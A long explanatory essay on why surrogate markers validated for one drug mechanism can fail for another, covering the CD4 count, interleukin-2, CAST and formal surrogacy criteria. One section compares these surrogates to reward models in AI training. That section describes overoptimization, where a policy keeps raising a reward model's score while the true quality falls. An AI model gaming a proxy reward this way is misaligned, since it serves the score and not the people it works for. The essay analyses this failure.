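# Why surrogate markers validated for one drug mechanism fail for a new one, and how reward models compare

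## What a surrogate is, what validating one means, and what a reward model is

Doctors count an HIV patient's CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys, to judge how far the disease has progressed and whether a drug is working. The count was a useful but imperfect guide for antiviral drugs, which stop the virus from copying itself, because drugs that raised it more tended to delay illness and death. Interleukin-2, an immune-signalling protein that makes CD4 cells multiply, also raised the count, but in large trials patients who received it fell ill and died about as often as those who did not.

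The CD4 count was a surrogate in all of these trials. A surrogate is a measurement that researchers use in place of a clinical outcome to judge whether a treatment works. A clinical outcome "describes or reflects how an individual feels, functions or survives", according to the *Glossary* (2016) of the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Having a stroke and being able to climb the stairs are both clinical outcomes. Blood pressure matters to a patient only because of what it leads to, so it is not a clinical outcome.

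A drug's mechanism of action is how it produces its effects in the body, and a drug class is a group of drugs that share a mechanism. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, by slowing the liver's production of cholesterol. Ezetimibe, which belongs to another class, lowers LDL by blocking the absorption of cholesterol from the gut. A blood test for LDL cannot show which of the two drugs lowered it.

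### Why trials use surrogates

Trials use surrogates mainly to save time. A trial that counts strokes has to run until enough people have had one, whereas an effective drug lowers blood pressure within weeks in most people who take it. Many trials of different blood pressure drugs have found that lowering systolic pressure reduces strokes, so a new trial can measure pressure instead and finish sooner with fewer patients, as the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reports that in early HER2-positive breast cancer, about six years pass before a fifth of patients have relapsed or died, and about 13 years before a fifth have died. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore report in roughly half the time.

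Once good drugs for high blood pressure exist, it is also unethical to give patients a placebo for years to see how many have strokes. Researchers could compare the new drug with an old one instead, but a trial large enough to show that the two prevent strokes equally well may be too long and costly to run.

Surrogates are therefore routine. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45 percent of its new drug approvals on a surrogate. *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) counted more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group for which the agency accepts them.

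### Candidate, reasonably likely, validated

The FDA sorts surrogates into three levels by the clinical evidence supporting them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation, and a company cannot base an application on it.

A reasonably likely surrogate has strong biological or epidemiological support but too little clinical data to validate it. It can support accelerated approval, a faster path for drugs that treat serious diseases and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA has required companies that use this path to run further trials after approval to check for the expected benefit. The path grew out of the HIV epidemic. According to the Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20 Part II*, the agency approved the HIV drug didanosine in 1991 because it produced a small rise in CD4 cells, before the trial's final results could show whether patients did better. Formal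 rules for accelerated approval followed in 1992.

A validated surrogate needs a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific clinical benefit. It can support traditional approval without an additional study to demonstrate that benefit directly. A marker is validated only for a particular outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as validated for the small-vessel complications of diabetes, such as damage to the eyes and kidneys, but the entry does not cover heart attacks.

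The evidence usually has to include several randomized trials. The working group allows exceptions where the marker lies directly in the disease pathway or is the disease itself. For example, the absence of detectable hepatitis C virus 12 weeks after treatment counts as validated, largely from observational studies, because clinicians regard it as a cure of the infection.

### Two kinds of association

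Validating a surrogate requires randomized trials because a marker can be associated with an outcome in two ways, and one can hold without the other. In an individual-level association, patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes. In a trial-level association, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate tend to have larger effects on the outcome.

A hypothetical trial illustrates the difference. One group of 100 patients receives a placebo, a second receives drug A and a third receives drug B, and each patient ends up with either a good or a poor marker. Each drug gives 30 more patients a good marker than the placebo does. Drug A also lowers those 30 patients' risk of death to the level that normally goes with a good marker, while drug B leaves its 30 patients' risk unchanged.

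| Group | Good marker | Deaths among them | Poor marker | Deaths among them | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 24 (40%) | 28 |
| Drug A | 70 | 7 (10%) | 30 | 12 (40%) | 19 |
| Drug B | 70 | 16 (23%) | 30 | 12 (40%) | 28 |

In every group, patients with a good marker die less often than patients with a poor one. This individual-level association holds even under drug B, which prevents no deaths. A researcher who looked only at the marker would rate the two drugs equally.

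To measure the trial-level association, statisticians need many randomized trials. Each trial is one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If every drug worked like drug A, trials that moved 10, 20 and 30 extra patients into the good column would prevent 3, 6 and 9 deaths, and the points would fall on a line. Adding drugs like B scatters them. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in the effect on the outcome that the effect on the surrogate accounts for. It runs from 0 (no use for prediction) to 1 (perfect prediction). There is no agreement on how high R² should be. Some agencies set cut-offs, but *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) argues that context must count as well.

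A doctor can use an individual-level association to predict how a patient is likely to fare, but a regulator needs a trial-level association to judge whether a new drug that changes a marker will also help people.

Breast cancer provides an example of a marker that predicts patients' outcomes but barely predicts treatments' effects on those outcomes. Some patients receive drugs before surgery, and if the tissue removed contains no remaining invasive cancer, they have had a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues review an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. A hazard ratio is normally the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group, but here it compares patients who had a complete response with those who did not. It was 0.44 for relapse, progression or death, so complete responders had these events at less than half the rate of the others.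 Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03 (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.25), which means that treatments' effects on the rate of complete responses explained almost none of the variation in their effects on relapse, progression or death.

The same review also describes an analysis of eight trials, with 21,480 patients, of HER2-targeting drugs given after surgery. The surrogate was survival without relapse, and the outcome was overall survival. The individual-level correlation was 0.90 and the trial-level R² was 0.85 after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. The choice of treatments may explain part of the difference between the two analyses. The 12 trials compared very different treatments, while the eight all tested one kind of therapy, and a marker predicts outcomes better across drugs that work alike.

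The FDA still accepts complete response as a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit, but it asks for evidence on long-term outcomes before it grants full approval. A drug can therefore receive accelerated approval before anyone has demonstrated a trial-level association.

### Validated on what?

Every R² describes treatments that have already been tested. It supports a prediction about a new drug only if that drug resembles them in the relevant ways, and the trials behind the R² cannot establish that resemblance. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* therefore requires investigators who use a surrogate to name the clinical outcome, the class of intervention and the population. Buyse and colleagues warn that even a good pooled analysis may not apply to a drug with a novel mechanism, and the FDA lists drug mechanisms beside the surrogates it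 accepts.

The evidence for a surrogate can come from a narrow range of drugs, as it does in Alzheimer's disease. Since 2021 the FDA has accepted the removal of amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, as a reasonably likely surrogate. Chen (2026), in *Surrogate endpoint in Alzheimer's disease*, pooled results for four drugs and found a correlation of 0.78 between the plaque a treatment removed and the slowing of decline. Chen did the work while employed by Biogen, which developed one of the four. All four are antibodies against amyloid with similar mechanisms, so the correlation is evidence about antibodies of that kind and doesn't cover a drug that prevents plaques from forming.

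The association can also weaken when the care around a drug changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the tumour grows predicted survival almost perfectly (R² of 0.98) across 10 early trials, when only one family of drugs was available to patients whose cancer had progressed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, from a period when more treatments were available after progression, the R² was 0.46. So a surrogate is only ever validated for particular treatments, in particular patients, under a particular standard of care, even when this isn't stated.

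### Reward models

Developers of AI systems also have trouble directly measuring what they want. They want a language model's answers to be helpful and accurate, but a person has to read an answer carefully to judge that, and training requires far more judgements than people can supply. The usual solution, which OpenAI described when writing about its work on the language model GPT-3, is to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict human preferences, and to use its predictions as the target. The system the developers are training is called the policy, and the quality the reward model is meant to estimate is called the true reward.

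Training a reward model typically starts with comparisons. The policy produces two outputs for the same request, and a person marks the better one. (In some systems another AI model does the marking.) The reward model gives each output a score, *r*, and a standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

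If the scores are equal, the reward model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose A 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, 88 percent. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The model's training distribution is the range of outputs it learned from and how often each occurred.

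Developers can then use the scores to select outputs or to train the policy. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This loop repeats many times, and no person reads most of the outputs.

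As the loop runs, the policy moves away from where it started. Developers measure the distance with KL divergence, which averages, over the trained policy's outputs, the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than it was under the starting policy. The unit is the nat. If a policy that chose evenly between two answers now picks one of them 90 percent of the time, it has moved 0.37 nats. A policy restricted to what used to be its top 1 percent of outputs has moved 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.2 nats when *n* is 64. Many developers reduce the score in proportion to the KL divergence to keep the policy from moving too far.

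Developers limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model from its starting point because too much training can keep raising the reward model's score while the true reward falls. This is called overoptimization. In OpenAI's work on summarizing text, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting model before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need an *n* of around 60,000 to get that far.

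KL divergence is only a rough guide to whether the policy's outputs still resemble the reward model's training data. It measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, whose outputs match the training distribution only if the comparisons came from that policy. It also doesn't show what has changed in the outputs.

A reward model's score corresponds to the surrogate in medicine, and the true reward to the clinical outcome. The comparisons that trained the reward model correspond to the trials that validated the marker. A drug with a new mechanism can move the marker by a route that none of those trials covered, and a policy far into its training can earn a high score with outputs that rarely appear in the comparisons. The claim to test is that these are the same failure, in which people learn a relationship from one set of causes and then rely on it for another. The similarity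 may also be only superficial, in which case the remedies that work for drugs may be useless for reward models.

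## Causal theory: how a marker can be right for one drug and wrong for another

A marker can predict the effects of every drug in one class and still fail for the first drug in another, even if nobody made a mistake in the old trials. A small model with invented numbers shows how.

Let D stand for the activity of a disease, M for a marker and Y for a patient's risk of a bad outcome, all on scales where lower is better. In untreated patients, and in patients who take any of the old drugs, the disease alone sets the marker, so M equals D. Risk depends on both:

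Y = 0.2M + 0.6D

The marker does some harm of its own, and the disease does the rest by a route that bypasses the marker.

The old drugs all work by reducing disease activity. A drug that lowers D by 10 also lowers M by 10. Risk falls by 8 in all, 2 through the marker and 6 through the other route. Researchers who measure only M and Y find, in every patient and every trial, that risk falls by 0.8 for every point the marker falls.

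A new drug acts directly on the marker without changing the disease. It also lowers M by 10, but risk falls by only 2. Suppose the drug has an off-target effect, meaning an effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate, and this effect adds 3 to the risk. The drug then raises risk by 1 overall. The table shows the results for a patient whose disease activity starts at 50.

| Treatment | D | M | Y | Change in Y predicted from M | Actual change in Y |
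|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 40 | | |
| Old drug | 40 | 40 | 32 | −8 | −8 |
| New drug | 50 | 40 | 38 | −8 | −2 |
| New drug with off-target harm | 50 | 40 | 41 | −8 | +1 |

The benefit predicted from the old trials is the same in the last three rows because the marker reading is the same. The 0.8 measured in those trials is the sum of two effects, 0.2 and 0.6, which the trials could not separate because M and D always moved together. Lowering M directly by 10 could therefore lower risk by anything from 0, if M only reflected the disease, to 8, if M caused all of the harm. Larger trials of old-class drugs would measure the 0.8 more precisely but would not narrow that range.

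### Four ways a surrogate fails

The biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, described four ways in which a surrogate can mislead.

**The marker is off the causal pathway.** It accompanies the disease without contributing to the outcome, so the 0.2 in the model would be zero. The Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reports an example from a talk by Fleming. Pregnant women with HIV who have higher CD4 counts are less likely to pass the virus to their babies, but raising the count with interleukin-2 does not reduce transmission.

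**The disease has several pathways, and the drug acts only on the one that runs through the marker.** This is how the marker exaggerates the benefit of the new drug without off-target harm.

**The drug acts on a pathway that bypasses the marker.** The drug can then benefit patients without changing the marker. Researchers running a trial in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, had originally planned to use the killing of bacteria as the surrogate. Interferon-gamma had no detectable effect on it but cut serious infections by 70 percent.

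**The drug has effects that are independent of the disease.** These off-target effects can be helpful or harmful. Fleming and DeMets thought they were usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate failed, but said they could only speculate about particular cases because nobody fully understood the diseases or the drugs, even in retrospect.

A new mechanism affects these four differently. Whether the marker is on a causal pathway and how many other pathways exist are facts about the disease, so no new drug alters them. These facts cause no errors while every drug works by reducing D, because that lowers both the marker and the risk. They start to matter when a drug changes M alone. Which pathways a drug acts on and what else it does in the body are facts about the drug, so a new mechanism can change them directly. Off-target effects can differ even between two drugs in the same class.

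A marker validated for one drug class may still work for a new one. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics but warned that it could mislead for newer drugs such as calcium channel blockers. By 2011 Fleming was citing blood pressure as one of the rare validated surrogates, based on data from many trials. The 1996 warning was reasonable because no completed trial had yet shown whether the newer drugs prevented heart attacks or deaths in people with high blood pressure but no heart disease.

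### Three formal criteria

Statisticians have tried to define exactly what makes a good surrogate, but a marker can meet any of their three best-known criteria for an old drug without establishing what effect a new drug will have.

The oldest comes from Ross Prentice, who published it in 1989. The surrogate must be correlated with the outcome, and it must capture the whole net effect of the treatment. In symbols, with T for treatment, the second condition is

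Y ⊥ T | M

which means that once a researcher knows a patient's marker value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The first condition is easy to check and the second is hard to satisfy. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 large HIV trials of drugs from a single class. CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of the eight trials in which treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight in which it did not.

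In the model, M satisfies the Prentice condition perfectly for the old drugs. Patients with a marker of 40 have a risk of 32 whether or not they took an old drug. Patients who reach 40 on the new drug have a risk of 38, or 41 with the off-target harm. The condition doesn't cover the new drug because T in the formula stood for the old drugs.

The Prentice condition can also hold by coincidence. Fleming pointed out in his 2011 talk that researchers only observe a drug's net effect. If a drug had a hidden benefit and an equal hidden harm, the two would cancel out, and the drug would look as if it worked entirely through the marker. A successor with the same harm but without the benefit would then do worse than the marker predicted.

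Steffen Lauritzen proposed a stricter criterion, the strong surrogate, in 2004. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) defines a strong surrogate as one through which the treatment's entire effect on the outcome passes. This criterion is causal, and M does not meet it even for the old drugs, because most of their benefit comes through D. The old trials would not reveal this, because Y = 0.2M + 0.6D and Y = 0.8M produce identical data whenever M equals D.

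Suppose, though, that M is a strong surrogate for the old drugs, so that Y = 0.8M. A new drug that lowers M by 10 and has an off-target harm of 3 would lower risk by 5 instead of 8. If the off-target harm were greater than 8, the drug would raise risk. The old drugs' lack of off-target effects is no evidence about whether the new drug has any.

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a criterion that compares each patient's marker under treatment with what it would have been without treatment. A marker M is a principal surrogate only if the treatment has no effect on the outcome in patients whose marker it would leave unchanged, a condition statisticians call causal necessity. Peter Gilbert and Michael Hudgens later argued for a second condition, causal sufficiency, which requires the treatment to affect the outcome in patients whose marker it changes.

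Nobody can sort patients into these groups directly, because each patient in a trial either receives the treatment or does not. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015), in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*, showed how to estimate the effect in each group by combining trials of the same treatment. The method can work with two trials if the treatment never worsens anyone's marker, and otherwise needs at least three. It also assumes that patients in the same group fare alike in every trial. With data from ten colon cancer trials, they found that survival without a relapse at three years met both requirements as a surrogate for being alive at five.

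In the model, M is a principal surrogate for the old drugs and also for the new drug, even though the new drug raises risk. The new drug lowers everyone's marker, so there are no patients with an unchanged marker in whom causal necessity could fail. Causal sufficiency also holds, because it requires only a nonzero change in risk and the drug changes risk by +1. Neither requirement specifies the size or direction of the effect on the outcome. A marker verified as a principal surrogate for drug A can therefore mislead researchers about drug B. Ma and colleagues credit Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim with showing in 2010 that principal surrogacy does not guarantee good predictions of a treatment's effect on the outcome.

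All three criteria apply to a marker paired with a specific treatment. To check any of them for a new drug, researchers need outcome data on that drug, which the marker was meant to spare them from collecting.

### Markers on the only path

One might object that some markers are safe for any drug. If a disease can harm patients only through M, then any drug that lowers M should help, whatever its mechanism.

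This objection is partly right. Fleming and DeMets say a surrogate is most likely to be valid in this arrangement, but they also require the drug's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the marker, which the objection leaves out. Even if the marker is on the only path from the disease to the outcome, the drug could still affect the outcome by another route.

Even when both conditions hold, the change in the marker may be too small or too brief to help. Fleming and DeMets raised this concern in 1996 about the first HIV protease inhibitors, which substantially lowered the amount of virus in the blood but only for a short time. A drug can also change a measurement without changing the thing being measured. A trial of finasteride for preventing prostate cancer used cancer found by biopsy as the surrogate. Finasteride shrinks the prostate and changes its texture, which could affect how often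 a biopsy gives a false positive.

The objection holds if the disease affects the outcome only through the marker, the drug has no important off-target effects, the change in the marker is large and lasting enough, and the measurement remains accurate under the drug. Undetectable hepatitis C virus after treatment comes close to meeting these conditions, because the marker is very nearly the disease itself. Even so, a drug that cleared the virus but damaged the heart could leave patients worse off.

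Old trials cannot establish even the part of this that concerns the disease. If the drugs in them all worked by lowering D, the results would be the same whether M lies on the only path from D to the outcome or merely reflects D. To tell these apart, researchers need something that changes M without changing D, such as a drug with another mechanism, a laboratory experiment or a genetic variant that shifts M from birth.

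At the 2011 forum, Richard Kuntz asked Fleming whether testing many kinds of treatment would solve the problem. Fleming agreed that consistent results from diverse mechanisms would support a marker, but said that blood lipids had seemed to have such support until torcetrapib improved them and increased deaths. Evidence from diverse drugs can show how much of the risk acts through the marker, but it cannot reveal an off-target effect of an untested drug.

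### The surrogate paradox

The new drug with off-target harm is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate is positively related to the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the paradox and showed that it can occur with a surrogate that meets any of the three criteria. It can arise from a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, from confounding, or when the treatment changes the surrogate in different patients from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome.

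The simplest source of failure is a direct effect of the drug on the outcome that bypasses the marker. In the model, an off-target harm of 3 outweighs a benefit of 2. Fleming described a trial that compared a high dose with a standard dose of epoetin, which raises the haematocrit (the share of the blood made up of red cells), in patients with kidney failure. Within each arm, a 10-point rise in haematocrit was associated with a 30 percent lower risk of death. The high dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, but the death rate was 30 percent higher. Fleming attributed the extra deaths to off-target effects, probably including blood clots. Both arms received the same drug, so a change of dose alone can make a marker misleading.

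Confounding occurs when something else drives both the marker and the outcome. Suppose the true formula is Y = D − 0.2M, where the marker is part of the body's defence and protects patients. In the old trials M equals D, so risk still falls by 0.8 for every point the marker falls. But a new drug that lowers M by 10 without changing D raises risk by 2, even with no off-target effect. This case falls outside Chen, Geng and Jia's definition, which requires the marker itself to improve the outcome. But a researcher with only the old trials could not distinguish this case from the original model.

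The paradox can also occur without a direct effect or confounding, if the treatment changes the marker in one group of patients and the marker affects risk in another. For example, a drug might lower M by 10 in half of all patients, whose risk does not depend on M. In the other half, it might raise M by 2, with each point adding 1 to their risk.

| | Change in M | Effect of one point of M on risk | Change in risk |
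|---|---|---|---|
| First half | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Average | −4 | 0.5 | +1 |

Here the marker M is a strong surrogate. On average, the drug lowers M and lowering M reduces risk, yet the drug raises risk. A new mechanism can cause this by changing M in different patients than the old drugs did.

Averages can also hide harm to individuals. Ma and colleagues constructed an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's marker, a better marker harms nobody, and the Prentice condition holds. The treatment raises the share of patients with a good outcome by 3 percentage points, but 23.5 percent of patients have a bad outcome with the treatment and would have had a good one without it. They found the same 23.5 percent in an example with a principal surrogate. Of the existing criteria they examined, only the strong surrogate rules out this harm without further assumptions,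 and only when the marker has two possible values. With three values, each step up the scale can harm a different small group of patients, and these groups can add up to a larger one.

### Carrying a relationship to a new study

The assumption behind every use of a surrogate can be written as an equation. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, consider an old Study A, which measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and a new Study B, which measured only the surrogate. Let μ(s) be the average outcome among patients whose surrogate value is s. There is one such curve for the treated group and one for the control group in each study. The standard assumption is that the curves are the same in both studies:

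μ_A1(s) = μ_B1(s) and μ_A0(s) = μ_B0(s)

where 1 marks the treated group and 0 the control group. This is a transportability assumption, meaning an assumption about when a relationship learned in one setting holds in another. If it is true, researchers can read each Study B patient's expected outcome off the Study A curves, average within each group and subtract. The result is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and it is correct even if the surrogate meets none of the formal criteria.

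In the model, the control curve is 0.8s in both studies. The treated curve is also 0.8s for the old drugs. For the new drug, a patient with a marker of s has disease activity of s + 10, so the curve becomes

0.2s + 0.6(s + 10) = 0.8s + 6

and the off-target harm makes it 0.8s + 9. The prediction of −8 is therefore wrong by exactly 6 or 9. The new mechanism has shifted the treated curve and left the control curve where it was. Researchers who checked the relationship in untreated patients, however many they studied, would find nothing wrong.

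Statisticians have derived conditions that exclude the surrogate paradox. One set, from Wu and colleagues in 2011, requires that the outcome improve as the surrogate improves in at least one group, and that treated patients do no worse than control patients with the same surrogate value. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes other conditions that researchers can test using only observed data.

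Hsiao and colleagues point out two difficulties with such conditions. Researchers can test them only in Study A, because Study B has no outcomes, so a passed test applies to Study B only if the curves really are identical. Many of the conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a failure is hard to interpret. For example, the new drug without off-target harm lowers risk by 2 overall, but it violates Wu's condition because at a marker of 40 its patients have a risk of 38, compared with 32 for untreated patients.

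### Bounding the risk

Hsiao and colleagues propose asking how far the curves would have to shift before the treatment did harm. Their method needs individual patients' surrogate and outcome values from both groups of Study A, and surrogate values from both groups of Study B. The analyst must also choose a family of possible curves, centred on those from Study A, and settings that control how far the Study B curves may differ from them. A computer draws several hundred pairs of curves from this family and calculates the treatment effect each pair implies.

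The method produces three results. The resilience probability is the share of draws in which the treatment does harm, so a high value is bad despite the name. The resilience bound is a cautious estimate of the effect, set so that, say, 90 percent of the draws exceed it. The resilience set contains all the settings for which that bound shows no harm.

A simplified version for the D-M-Y model lets only the treated curve shift, up or down by the same random amount at every marker value. The predicted benefit is 8, so the drug does harm if the upward shift exceeds 8. If the shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the results depend heavily on how widely they spread:

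| Standard deviation of the shift | Resilience probability | Resilience bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | benefit of 4.2 |
| 6 | 9% | benefit of 0.3 |
| 10 | 21% | harm of 4.8 |

The resilience set here contains all standard deviations up to about 6.2. The analyst still has to decide whether 3 or 10 is more realistic, and cannot do so from the old trials. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to estimate such settings from a single earlier study. Centring the shifts on zero also favours a drug known to bypass the disease, because the error for such a drug is likely to be in one direction.

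A test of the method used two HIV trials, each of which compared three drugs with two. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over 24 weeks, and the estimated resilience probability was 1.4 percent. The test was mild because the trials were so alike and the outcome, the amount of virus in the blood, was itself a laboratory marker.

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different gap in the evidence. A trial shows outcomes for treated and untreated patients, but never how the same patient would have fared both ways. Many pairings of the two sets of results fit the same data, and the pairing determines how closely changes in the marker track changes in the outcome within individual patients. Earlier work often assumed a convenient pairing. Liu and colleagues consider every pairing in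 a range the analyst allows, and rescale the marker to perform as well as possible under the least favourable one. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, is a conservative estimate of how much of the variation in patients' treatment effects the marker explains, and it falls towards zero if the data do not support the marker under the worst pairing.

Their method needs data from one randomized trial on baseline characteristics, surrogate values and outcomes, plus the baseline characteristics of the patients the result will apply to. To predict a treatment's effect on the outcome in a new trial, it also needs the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial.

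Liu and colleagues tested whether the 18-month change in kidney filtration rate could serve as a surrogate for the two-year change. They estimated the relationship between the two in each of three trials, then used each estimate to predict the two-year effect in a fourth trial, which tested a very-low-protein diet in 255 patients. Because the fourth trial had recorded two-year results, they could compare each prediction with the observed effect of 1.66.

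| Source trial | Patients | Score (standard error) | Predicted effect | Prediction with the convenient pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.28 (0.18) | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.60 (0.27) | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.00 (0.25) | 0.00 | 3.88 |

With the aliskiren trial as the source, the convenient pairing predicted more than twice the observed effect. The cautious method excluded the marker and predicted no effect, which was also wrong. The standard errors are too large to rank the three sources with confidence. The closest prediction for a diet came from a drug trial, but the surrogate and the outcome were the same measurement taken six months apart, so a change of mechanism could make little difference.

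The framework does not allow for such a change, because it assumes that patients with the same baseline characteristics have the same relationship between treatment, surrogate and outcome in both settings, and that only the mix of patients differs. A good score also does not by itself rule out the surrogate paradox in average effects. In the D-M-Y model, the old trials give Y = 0.8M for every patient with or without treatment, so the marker fits perfectly under every pairing. An analyst who applied the method to the new drug would still predict that it lowers risk by 8.

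## Outcome trials of drugs that moved an accepted marker by a new route

The drugs in the D-M-Y model are hypothetical, but researchers have also tested real drugs that changed an accepted marker by a new route, and recorded whether patients fell ill or died. Such trials are scarcer than lists of failed surrogates suggest, because in some of the most famous cases the marker had not been validated for any drug.

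### Never validated, or validated and then broken

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is probably the best-known case. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, although no randomized trial had shown that this saved lives. The CAST investigators first gave each patient a drug, then randomized only those whose extra beats it suppressed. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs tested, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

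Before CAST, doctors had an individual-level association and no trial-level one. The trial is a strong argument against relying on a marker with only that support. It isn't evidence about new mechanisms, because no older class of drugs had helped patients by suppressing the beats. HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, is largely similar. People with more of it have fewer heart attacks, but raising it with drugs has not consistently lowered the risk, as Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*.

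A surrogate is broken if at least one class of drugs improved the marker and the outcome together, and a drug with another mechanism later improved the marker without the expected benefit. Only these cases test whether a change of mechanism makes a good marker fail. The CD4 count in HIV and the usual measures of response in myeloma, a blood cancer, are both examples, though the CD4 count had a mixed record even with antiretroviral drugs.

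### Interleukin-2 and the CD4 count

Antiretroviral drugs raise the CD4 count by suppressing the virus that destroys CD4 cells. In the model's terms, they lower D, and M changes as a result.

Interleukin-2 injections raise the CD4 count largely by keeping CD4 cells alive for longer, not by acting on the virus. *Interleukin-2 therapy in patients with HIV infection* (2009) reports the results of two large trials, SILCAAT and ESPRIT, and *IL-2 in HIV* (Levin, 2009) reproduces most of that paper. All the patients took antiretroviral drugs, and half also received interleukin-2 in five-day cycles about eight weeks apart. SILCAAT planned six cycles and ESPRIT planned three at a higher dose, with further cycles to keep the count up.

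The amount of virus in the blood was similar in the two groups throughout both trials, and at every visit more than 80 percent of patients had the virus under good control. The trials therefore came close to an experiment in which M changes without D changing, which was impossible with the old drugs.

The main outcome was death or an opportunistic disease, meaning one that takes hold when the immune system is weak.

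| | SILCAAT | ESPRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,695 | 4,111 |
| CD4 count at entry (cells per cubic millimetre) | 50 to 299 | 300 or more |
| Median follow-up | 7.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Average extra CD4 cells with interleukin-2 | 53 | 159 |
| Opportunistic disease or death, interleukin-2 v. control | 110 v. 119 patients | 159 v. 165 patients |
| Hazard ratio predicted from the CD4 count | 0.80 | 0.74 |
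| Hazard ratio observed (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.70 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.16) |
| Hazard ratio for death from any cause | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Hazard ratio for potentially life-threatening events | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.34) | 1.23 (1.07 to 1.41) |

The investigators calculated the predicted hazard ratios from the patients who took antiretroviral drugs alone. In those patients they measured how steeply risk fell as the latest CD4 count rose, on a logarithmic scale. The slope was −3.339 in SILCAAT and −3.049 in ESPRIT for each tenfold increase in the count. Interleukin-2 raised the logarithm of the count by an average of 0.065 in SILCAAT and 0.099 in ESPRIT, which correspond to increases of about 16 and 26 percent. The predictions are then

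e^(−3.339 × 0.065) = 0.80 and e^(−3.049 × 0.099) = 0.74

This calculation assumes that a given CD4 count carries the same risk whether or not a patient received interleukin-2, which is the Prentice condition.

Each trial alone is weaker evidence against the prediction than "no clinical benefit" suggests. SILCAAT's confidence interval includes its predicted hazard ratio of 0.80, and ESPRIT's only just excludes its predicted 0.74. Averaging the two trials, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an observed hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.79 to 1.10) against a predicted 0.76. This combined result contradicts the prediction but leaves room for a modest benefit. The investigators add that noise in CD4 measurements makes the slope look shallower than it is, so the predicted benefit should have been even larger.

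The predictions allowed for the loss of the extra cells over time, because they used the average difference between the groups over the whole follow-up. In ESPRIT, the difference shrank from 185 cells after one year to 113 after six, as most patients stopped taking interleukin-2. In SILCAAT, it shrank from 99 to 38.

### Why the extra cells did not help

The investigators offered two explanations. One is that the extra cells do not help protect the patient. Each CD4 cell recognizes a particular target, and interleukin-2 multiplies existing cells whatever their target. A CD4 count also does not distinguish between types of CD4 cell. Most of the added cells are naive cells, which have not yet met an infection, or central memory cells, which are held in reserve. Antiretroviral therapy also restores effector memory cells, which the investigators thought were of most immediate use. The cells added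 by interleukin-2 also resembled regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses.

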